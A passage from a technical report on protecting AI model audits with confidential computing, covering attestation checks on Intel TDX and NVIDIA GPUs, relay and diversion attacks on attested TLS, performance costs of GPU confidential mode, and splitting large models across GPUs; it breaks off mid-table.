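Leaving out any one of these checks can undo the others. Without the nonce, the host operator could answer with a quote saved from an earlier run of the same image. An operator who had also stolen the enclave's private key during that run could then impersonate the enclave and read whatever the parties sent. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 security advisory for a similar flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. On AMD machines, its software could accept evidence with the report data empty or missing. The advisory has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

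The processor's quote can show that the right software is in the virtual machine even if the GPU has confidential mode switched off or runs firmware with a known flaw. If the parties skip the GPU's report, they could miss either problem, and the host operator might then be able to read the weights in the GPU's memory.

The parties also need to check that TDX's debug mode is off, because it lets the host inspect the virtual machine's memory. The software and its hashes are the same in this mode, so a verifier can detect it only from a separate flag in the quote. A verifier that compared every hash but ignored this flag would release its key to a machine whose memory the host operator can read.

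### How the processor's quote vouches for the GPU

Valid attestations from the processor and the GPU don't show that the two chips are in the same machine, because the GPU's report could come from an uncompromised H100 elsewhere. Intel's Trust Authority is meant to check both chips together, but this did not work on Google's machines when CENSUS ran its tests, so CENSUS linked the two attestations by hand.

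Its client program sent the server a nonce and received a quote containing that nonce and the hash of the server's certificate. The client then opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the server used the same certificate and asked for the GPU's attestation. The server generated a second nonce itself and checked that the GPU had confidential mode on, had development mode off and was ready for work. It then attested the GPU and returned NVIDIA's signed token, which the client checked against a policy.

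The link between the processor's quote and the GPU's report is weak because the client did not choose the second nonce and so cannot use it to tell whether the GPU's report is new. The client has to rely on the server program for that, and its only reason to do so is that the processor's quote covers the program. An altered server program could return an old token from a different GPU.

The designers could tighten this by deriving the GPU's nonce from values the client already has, such as n_GPU = H(n ‖ H(certificate)). The client could then recompute the nonce and recognise an old report. But an altered program could still forward the new nonce to a protected GPU elsewhere while sending the weights to an unprotected one. The NVIDIA driver is the component that can identify which GPU receives the data, because it carries out the key exchange with the card.

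CENSUS found that the GPU's report contains hashes of the VBIOS, of settings fused into the chip and of the firmware that the driver loads, but nothing that verifies the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange while the GPU's report correctly showed good firmware. The processor's measurements therefore have to include the driver. CENSUS suggests two Linux tools for this: dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash, and the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as they load.

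In CENSUS's set-up, a script installed the NVIDIA drivers when the machine first started. A hash of the boot files alone would cover the drivers only if those files contained or checked them. Building the driver into the image would be safer for an audit, so that both parties know its hash beforehand.

### Complete measurements and reproducible builds

A measurement is complete if it covers everything that could expose a secret or change the result of the audit. That includes the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, the GPU driver, the inference program, the investigating agent's software and the egress rules. Measuring a component is useless if nobody knows what its hash should be.

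CENSUS tried to predict the hashes for a standard Ubuntu system. It packed the kernel, its options and the files needed at start-up into a single file, which makes it harder to change one of them unnoticed. RTMR1 then matched the prediction, and RTMR2 stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected for a machine with no separate bootloader. RTMR0 was harder to predict because its value varies with events during start-up, and CENSUS did not compute it in advance. A verifier that cannot predict a register's value has to ignore the register or accept the first value reported, and either way an attacker might hide a change there.

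After every restart, the virtual machine had to put the GPU into a "ready" state before the GPU would run any work. The attestation report does not include this state, so CENSUS's server program had to check it.

Products have also had gaps of this kind. Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, runs software packages inside confidential virtual machines and generates policies that specify which packages may run. In August 2026 the company published an advisory because these policies did not detect every substituted package. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues rate the flaw's severity between 9 and 10. A host operator in an audit could perhaps exploit such a flaw to replace the egress filter with one that copies the tests.

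Whoever reviews the source code on the parties' behalf must also confirm that it compiles to the program whose hash was measured. Ordinary builds often give different hashes for the same source, because compilers insert dates, file paths or their own version details. A reproducible build fixes the tools and settings so that the same source always gives the same file. The developer and the evaluator can then each compile the image and compare hashes, so neither has to trust the other's compiled copy.

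CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs quotes and got the same hash as the official version. It also found that Intel's build script reuses an older build environment if one is on the machine, which can change the result. At the time, Intel offered no way to reproduce the build of the TDX control module, which isolates the virtual machines from the host. The quote's field for the module's signer was also empty, so a verifier could only compare the module's hash with a value that someone else supplied.

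Google's virtual firmware is similar. Google supplies a tool for checking the firmware's hash but does not release the source code. In June 2026 the certificate company DigiCert announced a service, developed with Google Cloud, that will independently attest machines and workloads on Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). A second signature would make it harder for Google to substitute altered firmware unnoticed, but an evaluator still could not learn from it what the approved firmware does.

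Reproducible builds also help less when one side keeps parts of an audit secret, because the other side cannot compile source code it isn't allowed to see. Trask and colleagues therefore propose approving partly redacted code.

Fixing every version makes it harder to update software during an audit. When CENSUS installed version 565 of the NVIDIA driver instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. If NVIDIA patches a security flaw during an audit, the parties may therefore have to test a new image, agree on its hashes and start again.

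### Code that arrives after launch

Attestation lets a workload's owner "verify the initial state", according to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in cloud-hosted confidential virtual machines. The launch measurements don't change if an investigating agent writes a new script three hours into the audit. They cover the program that runs the script, such as a Python interpreter, but not the script itself, a prompt that changes the agent's plan, or an attack that takes over a program already in memory. Requesting a new attestation quote every minute would not help, because each would contain the same launch values.

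The runtime registers partly address the problem of scripts that nobody approved beforehand. Before running a script, the measured software could hash it and extend a register with the hash. Later quotes would commit the enclave to an ordered record of what ran, and the evaluator could compare that record with the scripts it received after the audit. But the parties could only discover a leak this way after it had happened. To prevent one, they have to inspect and measure a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops any script from reaching the network or the keys, and rely on it for code they haven't seen.

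A person can also enter the virtual machine after launch. Many cloud companies manage software with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use the command *kubectl exec* to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and have effectively full control of it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator's commands run inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues assume this access is possible in their design and describe no test of it.

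Their remedy is to release keys to one attested application rather than to the whole virtual machine. A kernel module covered by the boot measurements hashes the application and signs the result. A separate service, running in its own trusted execution environment, sends the keys only if the hash satisfies the user's policy. The kernel's memory-dump functions are also switched off, so an administrator who gets in cannot use them to copy the application's memory.

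This makes the administrator's job harder, but the boundary inside the virtual machine is enforced by software. In the speed tests, the application's memory had no encryption of its own, so someone who found a kernel flaw could presumably still read it. The attestation trial also skipped some checks. The team did not verify the test processor's root key, because the processor was a pre-production model whose key Intel's verification library did not recognise. The team also ignored GPU measurements that its verifier did not recognise. Two of the four researchers work for Scontain, whose SCONE software the design uses. For an audit, leaving the remote-session service out of the image would be simpler, provided the cloud company can run the machine without it.

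### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

These checks protect a party's secrets only if the party sends them to the machine it checked. Internet connections normally use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. In the opening handshake, the two ends agree on keys and the server proves its name with a certificate. Attested TLS combines this handshake with an attestation.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which send the attestation in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker on the network can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in an enclave. The researchers call this a diversion attack.

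The secrets stay protected on the other machine if it is sound, but they are at risk if the attacker has broken it, for example by stealing its attestation key. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that one compromised machine anywhere could undermine every connection of this type. An audit would be a good target because the developer has a copy of the approved image. If the developer wanted the tests badly enough, it could run the image on a machine it had broken in its own laboratory and redirect the evaluator's connection there, and every measurement would still match the approved image.

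CVE-2026-33697 is a different vulnerability that allows a relay attack. The attacker sits between the client and the genuine enclave, passes the client's nonce to the enclave, and returns the enclave's signed evidence to the client. The client accepts the evidence but has agreed on encryption keys with the attacker, not the enclave. The attack works if the evidence contains only a nonce.

Adding the server's public key to the evidence helps, because the attacker then needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. Slides by Sardar (2026) show how the attack works again if that private key leaks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by an adversary who controls the network, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, including nonces, the server's public key, a value derived from the handshake, and combinations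 of these. They found that none of the seven prevented relays.

In a relay attack, the attestation proves that a genuine enclave with the approved software has just answered the client's nonce, but not that the client's messages are encrypted for that enclave.

The attack on the stronger designs requires a leaked TLS key. Enclaves are meant to prevent such leaks, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that ordinary software in the virtual machine generates the key. That software may use poor random numbers, or start from a copied state and generate the same key twice. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. The parties cannot tell from a quote containing the right public key how the software made the private key or who else has it. An investigating agent that runs its own code in the same virtual machine could also leak the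 key, unless the sandbox blocks its access to the key.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. The problem extends beyond Cocos AI. Privasys, another maker of enclave software, confirmed the problem in July 2026, and the draft standard's writers withdrew it later that month. Sardar's talk, also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, lists Meta's AI system as affected too, although the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that system extensively and missed the attack. In an individual draft that the standards body has not endorsed, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable as of September. Several vendors have acknowledged the underlying flaw.

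*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a milder view, calling a design robust if the evidence contains session data such as the server's certificate. Unlike the stricter view, this assumes that the private key stays secret. CENSUS's client relied on the same assumption, since it tied the quote to the connection through a nonce and a certificate hash.

### Proposed repairs

In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement that moves the attestation to after the handshake. It uses an existing TLS feature that lets one end of an open connection send further credentials in a message tied to that connection's secrets. A relaying attacker has separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different secrets, so evidence made for one isn't valid on the other. The formal analysis of this proposal was still under way when Sardar gave his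 talk.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) likewise ties evidence to the current connection, without changing existing applications. It keeps a separate check of the server's identity, which should also make diversion harder. Its tests used confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, so the results may not apply to Intel or AMD. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the private key with an SVSM, a small module that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with more privileges than the operating system.

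Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the flaw affects one way of building a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He recommends attesting the machine before providing secrets, and says his company's product already does so. The key service described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic follows the same order, which protects well against a plain relay but doesn't help if the enclave's private key leaks or the attestation comes from a compromised machine.

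To guard against a compromised machine, the parties need proof of where it is or who runs it. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. This would usefully reassure both parties if an independent cloud company were the host, but it would not reassure an evaluator whose tests run on the developer's own machines.

Unlike a public web service, an audit uses a few machines that the parties can choose in advance. Each of Intel's certificates is specific to one processor, so an evaluator could insist on quotes from particular chips and reject a connection diverted to another machine, even if that machine ran the expected software. The evaluator would first have to learn which identifiers belong to the right machines, which Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list as an open question. If the host operator supplied the identifiers,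 it could include one from a machine it had already compromised. The evaluator might have to send someone to the data centre to record the identifiers, and again later to check that nobody had tampered with the machines.

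## What confidential mode costs on a single GPU

Published measurements suggest that if a machine can finish 100 test runs before an audit's deadline in ordinary mode, it would finish between 61 and 99 in confidential mode. The range is wide because confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic but slows its exchanges with the CPU, and AI programs differ greatly in how often they make these exchanges.

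### Arithmetic and copying

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each decoding step, the GPU produces one token for every conversation it is handling, and the number of conversations is called the batch size. The GPU spends most of the step reading weights from its own memory and multiplying matrices. Hopper GPUs leave that memory unencrypted, so this work requires no decryption.

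In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a B300, a GPU from the later Blackwell generation, with confidential mode on and off. Multiplying large matrices was 0.2% slower with the mode on, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A test of GPU memory was 9% slower, a drop they call modest but don't explain. Someone should investigate the cause, because decoding speed depends heavily on how fast the GPU can read its memory.

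Copying data to and from the processor slows down much more, because everything passes through the staging buffer in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this on a B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They kept the host, disks and GPU the same and changed only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of virtual machine. Copies of a megabyte or more took about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, or roughly 10 GB/s. Encryption for each GPU runs on one processor core at a time, so extra threads don't help, and with 16 threads, copies to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB/s.

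The time a small copy takes barely depends on its size. At the speeds in the same test, a 4-kilobyte copy takes about 31 microseconds and a 64-kilobyte copy about 35. Encryption accounts for only 3 to 6 of those microseconds.

Another part of the paper gives a speed of 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU in confidential mode, against 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode, and does not explain why this differs from the 10 GB/s figure. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB/s against 55.5 GB/s on the B300, which supports the higher figure. The difference matters when loading a model but hardly afterwards, because the weights stay on the GPU. At a batch size of 128, the tokens sent back to the processor after each step total about 512 bytes.

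### Submitting operations

The processor also has to submit operations, such as matrix multiplications, to the GPU one at a time. Asad and Grunseid found that each submission takes 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. Waiting for the GPU to finish takes practically the same time in both modes. Their ordinary-mode figure is within the range of 2 to 5 microseconds that *Theodosian* (2025) gives for a different kind of GPU workload.

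They attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel to the GSP, the unit that manages the GPU. That explanation is doubtful, because Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's driver in the operating system's kernel, while CUDA programs submit their work through SEC2 and the copy engines. By their account, the copy engines can decrypt the submitted commands and encrypt the completion signal, which would also take time. The measured delay is the same either way, but anyone trying to reduce it would need to know which engine causes it.

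Programs can avoid most submissions with a CUDA graph. The program records a fixed sequence of operations once and uploads it to the GPU, and the processor then replays the whole sequence with a single instruction. In eager mode, the processor submits every operation separately. Graphs can also save time on ordinary machines. In *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026), a small job on an RTX 4090 took 7.2 milliseconds as a graph and 16.5 in eager mode, while the times for a large job were within 2% of each other.

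Asad and Grunseid wrote a program to test how much graphs help in confidential mode. It imitates one decoding step of a 36-layer model at batch size 8, making about 181 submissions and copying a result back to the processor.

| How the step runs | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The price per submission explains only part of the eager result:

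Predicted extra time: 181 × (15.7 − 3.45) µs ≈ 2.2 ms

Measured extra time: 6.36 − 2.64 ≈ 3.7 ms

Asad and Grunseid do not explain the remaining 1.5 milliseconds. Copying the result back can't be the cause, because the graphed step also copies it back, and confidential mode adds only 0.09 milliseconds to that step.

Some of the remainder could come from losing the overlap between the processor's submissions and the GPU's work. In ordinary mode, 181 submissions take 0.62 milliseconds of processor time, but the eager step is only 0.14 milliseconds longer than the graphed one, so the GPU must have been working during most of the submissions. If confidential mode prevented this overlap altogether, it would add another 0.48 milliseconds, still leaving about a millisecond unexplained.

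The measured slowdown averages about 20 microseconds per submission over all 181 submissions. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds "a floor" and measured about 31 on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode. A figure of 20 seems safer than 12 for planning an audit.

The formula was more accurate on real software. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, breaks its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step. With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B at batch size 8, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. That increase of 2.28 milliseconds is close to the formula's prediction of 2.22 milliseconds (185 submissions × 12 microseconds).

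### Small copies and blocked schedulers

Yin and Wang reject this explanation for their own vLLM tests on the B300. They report that eager mode slowed the machine equally with confidential mode on and off, though they give no figures. They attribute the slowdown to small copies instead. In a run at batch size 128, they traced nearly all of it to 1,138 copies, about six per step, that each took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. They infer a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per copy.

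Yin and Wang's other results make it hard to accept that confidential mode generally adds that much delay. In a separate test, a 32-byte copy from the GPU took only 40 microseconds in confidential mode. Changes to vLLM that combined small copies or reused memory barely helped. The long copies may therefore have been waiting behind other work, with the profiler counting the wait as part of the copy. Yin and Wang acknowledge that they did not trace what the driver was doing.

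Changing the scheduler, the part of vLLM that decides when each piece of work happens, did help. Normally it prepares the next step while the last step's tokens are still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for that copy to finish, even if the copy was set to run in the background, so arranging the overlap adds work without saving any time. When Yin and Wang turned the overlap off, throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second.

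The remaining loss is described as about 1%, relative to the 4,153 that an ordinary machine reached with the same feature off. But an ordinary machine would normally have the feature on, which raised its result to 4,522. Confidential mode is still 9% below that figure.

Asad and Grunseid found the same problem in SGLang, another serving program. On the B200, the small model Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its throughput at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, because it kept waiting for the CPU. A model whose design already prevents the overlap lost only about 2%.

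The two explanations may fit different workloads. At batch size 8, a step lasts a few milliseconds, so extra submission time is hard to overlap with GPU work. At batch size 128, a step lasts more than 20 milliseconds, so the processor can submit operations well ahead, and a blocked scheduler matters more. Software that communicates less often between the processor and the GPU would help with both problems.

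### Why published figures disagree

Most of the people who measured this overhead have an interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, both of which sell confidential computing for AI. Phala staff also led *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), with a grant from the GPU rental company io.net and the IOG Foundation. Schambach and colleagues include employees of the cloud company STACKIT and of Scontain. NVIDIA published its own results for the GPUs it sells.

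Two studies are more independent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) is academic work, but Intel, whose processors it also tested, provided money and hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), work for Anonym, Mozilla's advertising company.

The table gives each loss as a share of the throughput of the same or an equivalent GPU with confidential mode off. This required converting some of the published figures.

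| Study | GPU and model | Batch size or load | Software | Baseline machine | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | SGLang with patches | Ordinary VM, same host | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16–64 | SGLang, overlap off | Ordinary VM, same host | 2–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | SGLang as shipped | Ordinary VM, same host | 34–39% |
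| Yin and Wang | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | vLLM, default scheduler | Confidential mode off | 21% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 1–64 | TensorRT-LLM | Ordinary VM | About 26–39% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | vLLM 0.5.4 | Confidential mode off | 9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, Llama2 7B | Various | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ordinary Azure VM | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests/s | Not named | Ordinary Google VM | 15% |
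| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests/s | Not named | Ordinary Google VM | 17% |
| NVIDIA | Several B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | SGLang with patches | Ordinary VM | 1–8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the papers calculate their percentages. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%. If that meant lost throughput, the time between tokens would have grown by as much as 169%, but they measured an increase of at most 73.9%. They seem to have divided the difference by throughput in confidential mode instead of ordinary throughput, which would make the actual loss about 26% to 39%. Wang and colleagues state that they calculated their differences this way, so their published 17.7% and 21.1% become 15.0% and 17.5% relative to ordinary throughput.

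The percentage slowdown also depends on how fast the model runs without confidential mode, because a fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter step. Zhu and colleagues found almost no slowdown with a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, but in their set-up the model produced only 2.5 tokens a second with or without confidential mode. A one-millisecond delay would not show up at that speed, so their result is little guide to how much confidential mode would slow a large model on well-tuned software.

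Two tests of Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 suggest that the software itself can add delays. At batch size 1, Zhu and colleagues' figures imply an extra 0.73 milliseconds per token. That delay would explain the 73.9% increase that Schambach and colleagues saw only if their ordinary machine produced a token every millisecond. But they stored the weights at one byte each, about 8 gigabytes, and an H200 needs 1.7 milliseconds just to read them, so their software must have added a longer delay per token.

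In their test, Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B 10 requests a second, but in another of their experiments the same machine never completed more than 1.54 a second. Unless the requests in that experiment were much longer, most of the delay they recorded before the first token was time spent in a queue. The 22% increase in that delay would then mainly reflect lower throughput, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an idle machine responds. NVIDIA's test is not a single-GPU comparison, because its 397-gigabyte model does not fit on one B300 and the result includes the overhead of traffic between GPUs.

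The "under 1%" result also needs care because it comes from a 72-billion-parameter model with patched software, while the 39% comes from an 8-billion-parameter model without the patches. Even without the patches, fixed delays would take up a smaller share of a larger model's running time. Asad and Grunseid do report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching ordinary mode, but they don't name the model. A loss of a few percent seems achievable on Blackwell for people who know the software well. An evaluator who installs a standard release should expect a considerably larger loss.

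### What matters to an audit

An investigating agent usually waits for each reply before it writes its next message, so a single investigation runs at batch size 1, where fixed delays have the largest relative effect. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token by 38% for a 32-token prompt but by 11% for a 1,024-token prompt. The absolute delays are small. In Zhu and colleagues' H200 test, the wait for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 30 to 36 milliseconds, which adds up to about six seconds over a thousand exchanges.

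Running many investigations at once spreads the overhead of each submission over more conversations. This does not help if the scheduler is blocked, as the rise from 34% to 39% on unpatched SGLang shows. It can also fill the GPU's memory with each conversation's intermediate results, which are stored to avoid reprocessing the whole transcript at every turn. Serving software may move these results to the CPU's memory and fetch them back. Yin and Wang found that fetching them in confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and that turning off overlapped scheduling brought it down to 413. For long interviews, it seems better to limit the number of simultaneous conversations so that all their stored results stay in GPU memory. Tools that read activations also add transfers between the GPU and CPU.

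A slow audit will be difficult to diagnose because confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters and event timers, as well as NVIDIA's profiling tools. The timers may even return negative durations. Serving software often uses these timers at start-up to choose the fastest version of each operation, so it can choose a slower one without anyone noticing. Asad and Grunseid, like NVIDIA, replaced the timers with a clock inside the GPU that still works.

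The parties should therefore tune the software in confidential mode before the audit, using a public model of similar size. A configuration that performs best on an ordinary machine can be the wrong choice in confidential mode, as happened with the vLLM scheduler on the B300. The parties can still measure tokens per second in the normal way.

Start-up also takes longer in confidential mode. Filling a B200 with 180 GB of weights takes 18 seconds at 10 GB/s, but ordinary loading software is much slower. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model, while their own loader, with its connections to the GPU prepared in advance, took 8.4 seconds. They present this as a 34-fold slowdown, but both times were measured in confidential mode, so the difference reflects the loader rather than the mode. An audit also has to decrypt the weights from disk first.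 At 13.9 GB/s, which Asad and Grunseid give as the limit of one processor core, this would add about 13 seconds for 180 GB.

Loading a model once takes little time relative to an audit that lasts days, but loading time adds up if the evaluator keeps switching between versions of the subject model, for example with and without safeguards. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 swapped three small models in and out as requests arrived. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by finishing all the tests on one version before loading the next.

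Restarts are harder to avoid. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in a faulty state that slowed later ones, so they restarted the machine before every measurement. In one early run, they had measured a 16% performance loss on a workload whose actual loss is 2%. In an audit, each restart requires a new attestation, releasing both parties' keys again and reloading the weights. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how many restarts the key services will allow.

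## Fitting a frontier model across many GPUs

The largest models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so the developer has to spread them over several. The enclave then has to protect the data the GPUs send each other as well as their traffic with the CPU.

### How much memory the two models need

The weights take up a predictable amount of memory:

Bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers of closed frontier models do not disclose their sizes, so this calculation assumes them. Suppose the subject model has 1.05 trillion parameters and the investigating agent has 744 billion. At 8 bits per parameter, the subject model needs 1,050 GB. Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on each of their B200 GPUs, so a server with eight of them has 1,464 GB. That is enough for the subject model but not for both models, which together need 1,794 GB. Yin and Wang observed 267 GiB per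 B300 GPU, or about 2,290 GB for eight, which exceeds that total.

| Format of the weights | Subject model | Agent | Both | Left on eight B200s | Left on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 744 GB | 1,794 GB | Does not fit | About 500 GB |
| Subject at 8 bits, agent at 4 | 1,050 GB | 372 GB | 1,422 GB | 42 GB | About 870 GB |
| Both at 4 bits | 525 GB | 372 GB | 897 GB | 567 GB | About 1,400 GB |

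The memory not used by the weights has to hold the activations and the stored intermediate results of every conversation. An 8-bit subject model and a 4-bit agent leave only about 5 GB free on each B200. Confidential mode reserves 0.7 GB of that for the driver, and the scaling factors that 4-bit formats usually store next to the weights could use up the rest, so in practice this combination needs B300s.

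Storing weights in fewer bits rounds them, and this can change how a model behaves. If the developer sells an 8-bit version, the evaluator has good reason to refuse a 4-bit copy. If memory is short, the evaluator should instead compress its own agent and check before the audit that the agent investigates as well as it did uncompressed.

An older server with eight 80 GB H100s could hold this subject model only at 4 bits, with no room for the agent. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's newest generation, has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA specifications reproduced by the cloud vendor Spheron. That is enough to hold eleven copies of the 8-bit pair.

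### Dividing the work between GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits the individual weight matrices. To multiply an input X by a matrix W on n GPUs, the software can cut W into n horizontal strips and X into matching pieces:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + XₙWₙ

Each GPU computes one of the products. In every layer, the GPUs then add up their results and each receives the total, an exchange called an all-reduce. If a layer's output is 8,000 numbers wide at two bytes each, the result is 16 kilobytes for one token and 512 megabytes for a 32,000-token prompt. Processing a long prompt therefore sends far more data between the GPUs at once than generating the reply, which the model does one token at a time.

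Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The developer places different experts on different GPUs. Each token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. This produces many small messages between all the GPUs, known as all-to-all traffic.

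With data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model, or of some of its layers, and handles a share of the conversations. The GPUs communicate little when the model is only answering questions. In training, they must combine their gradients after each batch so the copies stay identical. A trillion-parameter model is too large to copy onto every GPU, but the developer can copy the attention layers and distribute the experts.

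A model can also be split with pipeline parallelism, where each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its activations to the GPU with the next block.

Once the model has loaded, most of the traffic between GPUs consists of activations, while the weights stay in each GPU's memory. Someone who could read the activations from early layers might be able to work out the prompt. An unprotected link between GPUs may therefore be a greater danger to the evaluator's tests than to the developer's weights.

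### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA's first confidential software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A GPU cannot read another GPU's protected memory. Gu and colleagues explain that to exchange data securely, the sending GPU has to encrypt the data and write it to the staging buffer in main memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* also describes communication through the host as the secure option for several H100s. One GPU transfers about 10 GB/s through a staging buffer, so the 512-megabyte result in the example above would take about 50 milliseconds to send in every layer.

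NVIDIA later released protected PCIe mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s. This mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them to a single confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. The attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA supports the mode only on air-cooled servers, and only with NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs. A developer whose inference code uses custom communication routines would have to replace them for the audit.

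A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could read the unencrypted NVLink traffic, but describes some obstacles. Equipment that decodes NVIDIA's proprietary protocol is probably hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and tapping the link might cause errors that the user would notice. These obstacles should deter most cloud technicians, but they are less reassuring when the developer owns the server and has months to perfect the tap.

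*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Blackwell mode that also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. A forum reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* attributes the mode's speed to encryption hardware built into NVLink. Gu and colleagues could report only that NVIDIA planned this feature, but Yin and Wang, and separately Asad and Grunseid, have since used it. On Yin and Wang's B300 server, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and two GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB/s inside a confidential virtual machine. Neither team reports tapping a link to check that the data was encrypted, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly exclude security from their study.

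A Blackwell server can also run several enclaves at once. On the B300 machine, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two groups of four could hold the 8-bit subject model and the 8-bit agent in separate confidential virtual machines. Yin and Wang started two such virtual machines at once, and the GPUs in both passed attestation, but a software fault kept GPU programs from running in either. A Fabric Manager bug also stopped their test of all eight GPUs together. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a host to go to one virtual machine.

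The host operator controls Fabric Manager, and the confidential virtual machine cannot verify the program, its settings or the routes it has programmed into the switches. In this respect Blackwell's arrangement is weaker than protected PCIe mode, where the switches belong to the virtual machine. If the encryption works as NVIDIA describes, a wrong route should deliver only scrambled data, so the host operator could more easily use this control to interrupt an audit than to read its data. A published test of this would be useful.

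NVIDIA advertises Vera Rubin as the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* says the rack's confidential features extend to Vera, NVIDIA's own processor, which replaces an Intel or AMD chip. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the racks have entered production and lists cloud companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, though they may not all rent out a whole rack as one enclave. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native performance at this scale, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested that yet.

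| Hardware | Most GPUs in one enclave | NVLink traffic | Stage reached by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, first release | 1 | Not in use | Shipped; outside teams have measured it |
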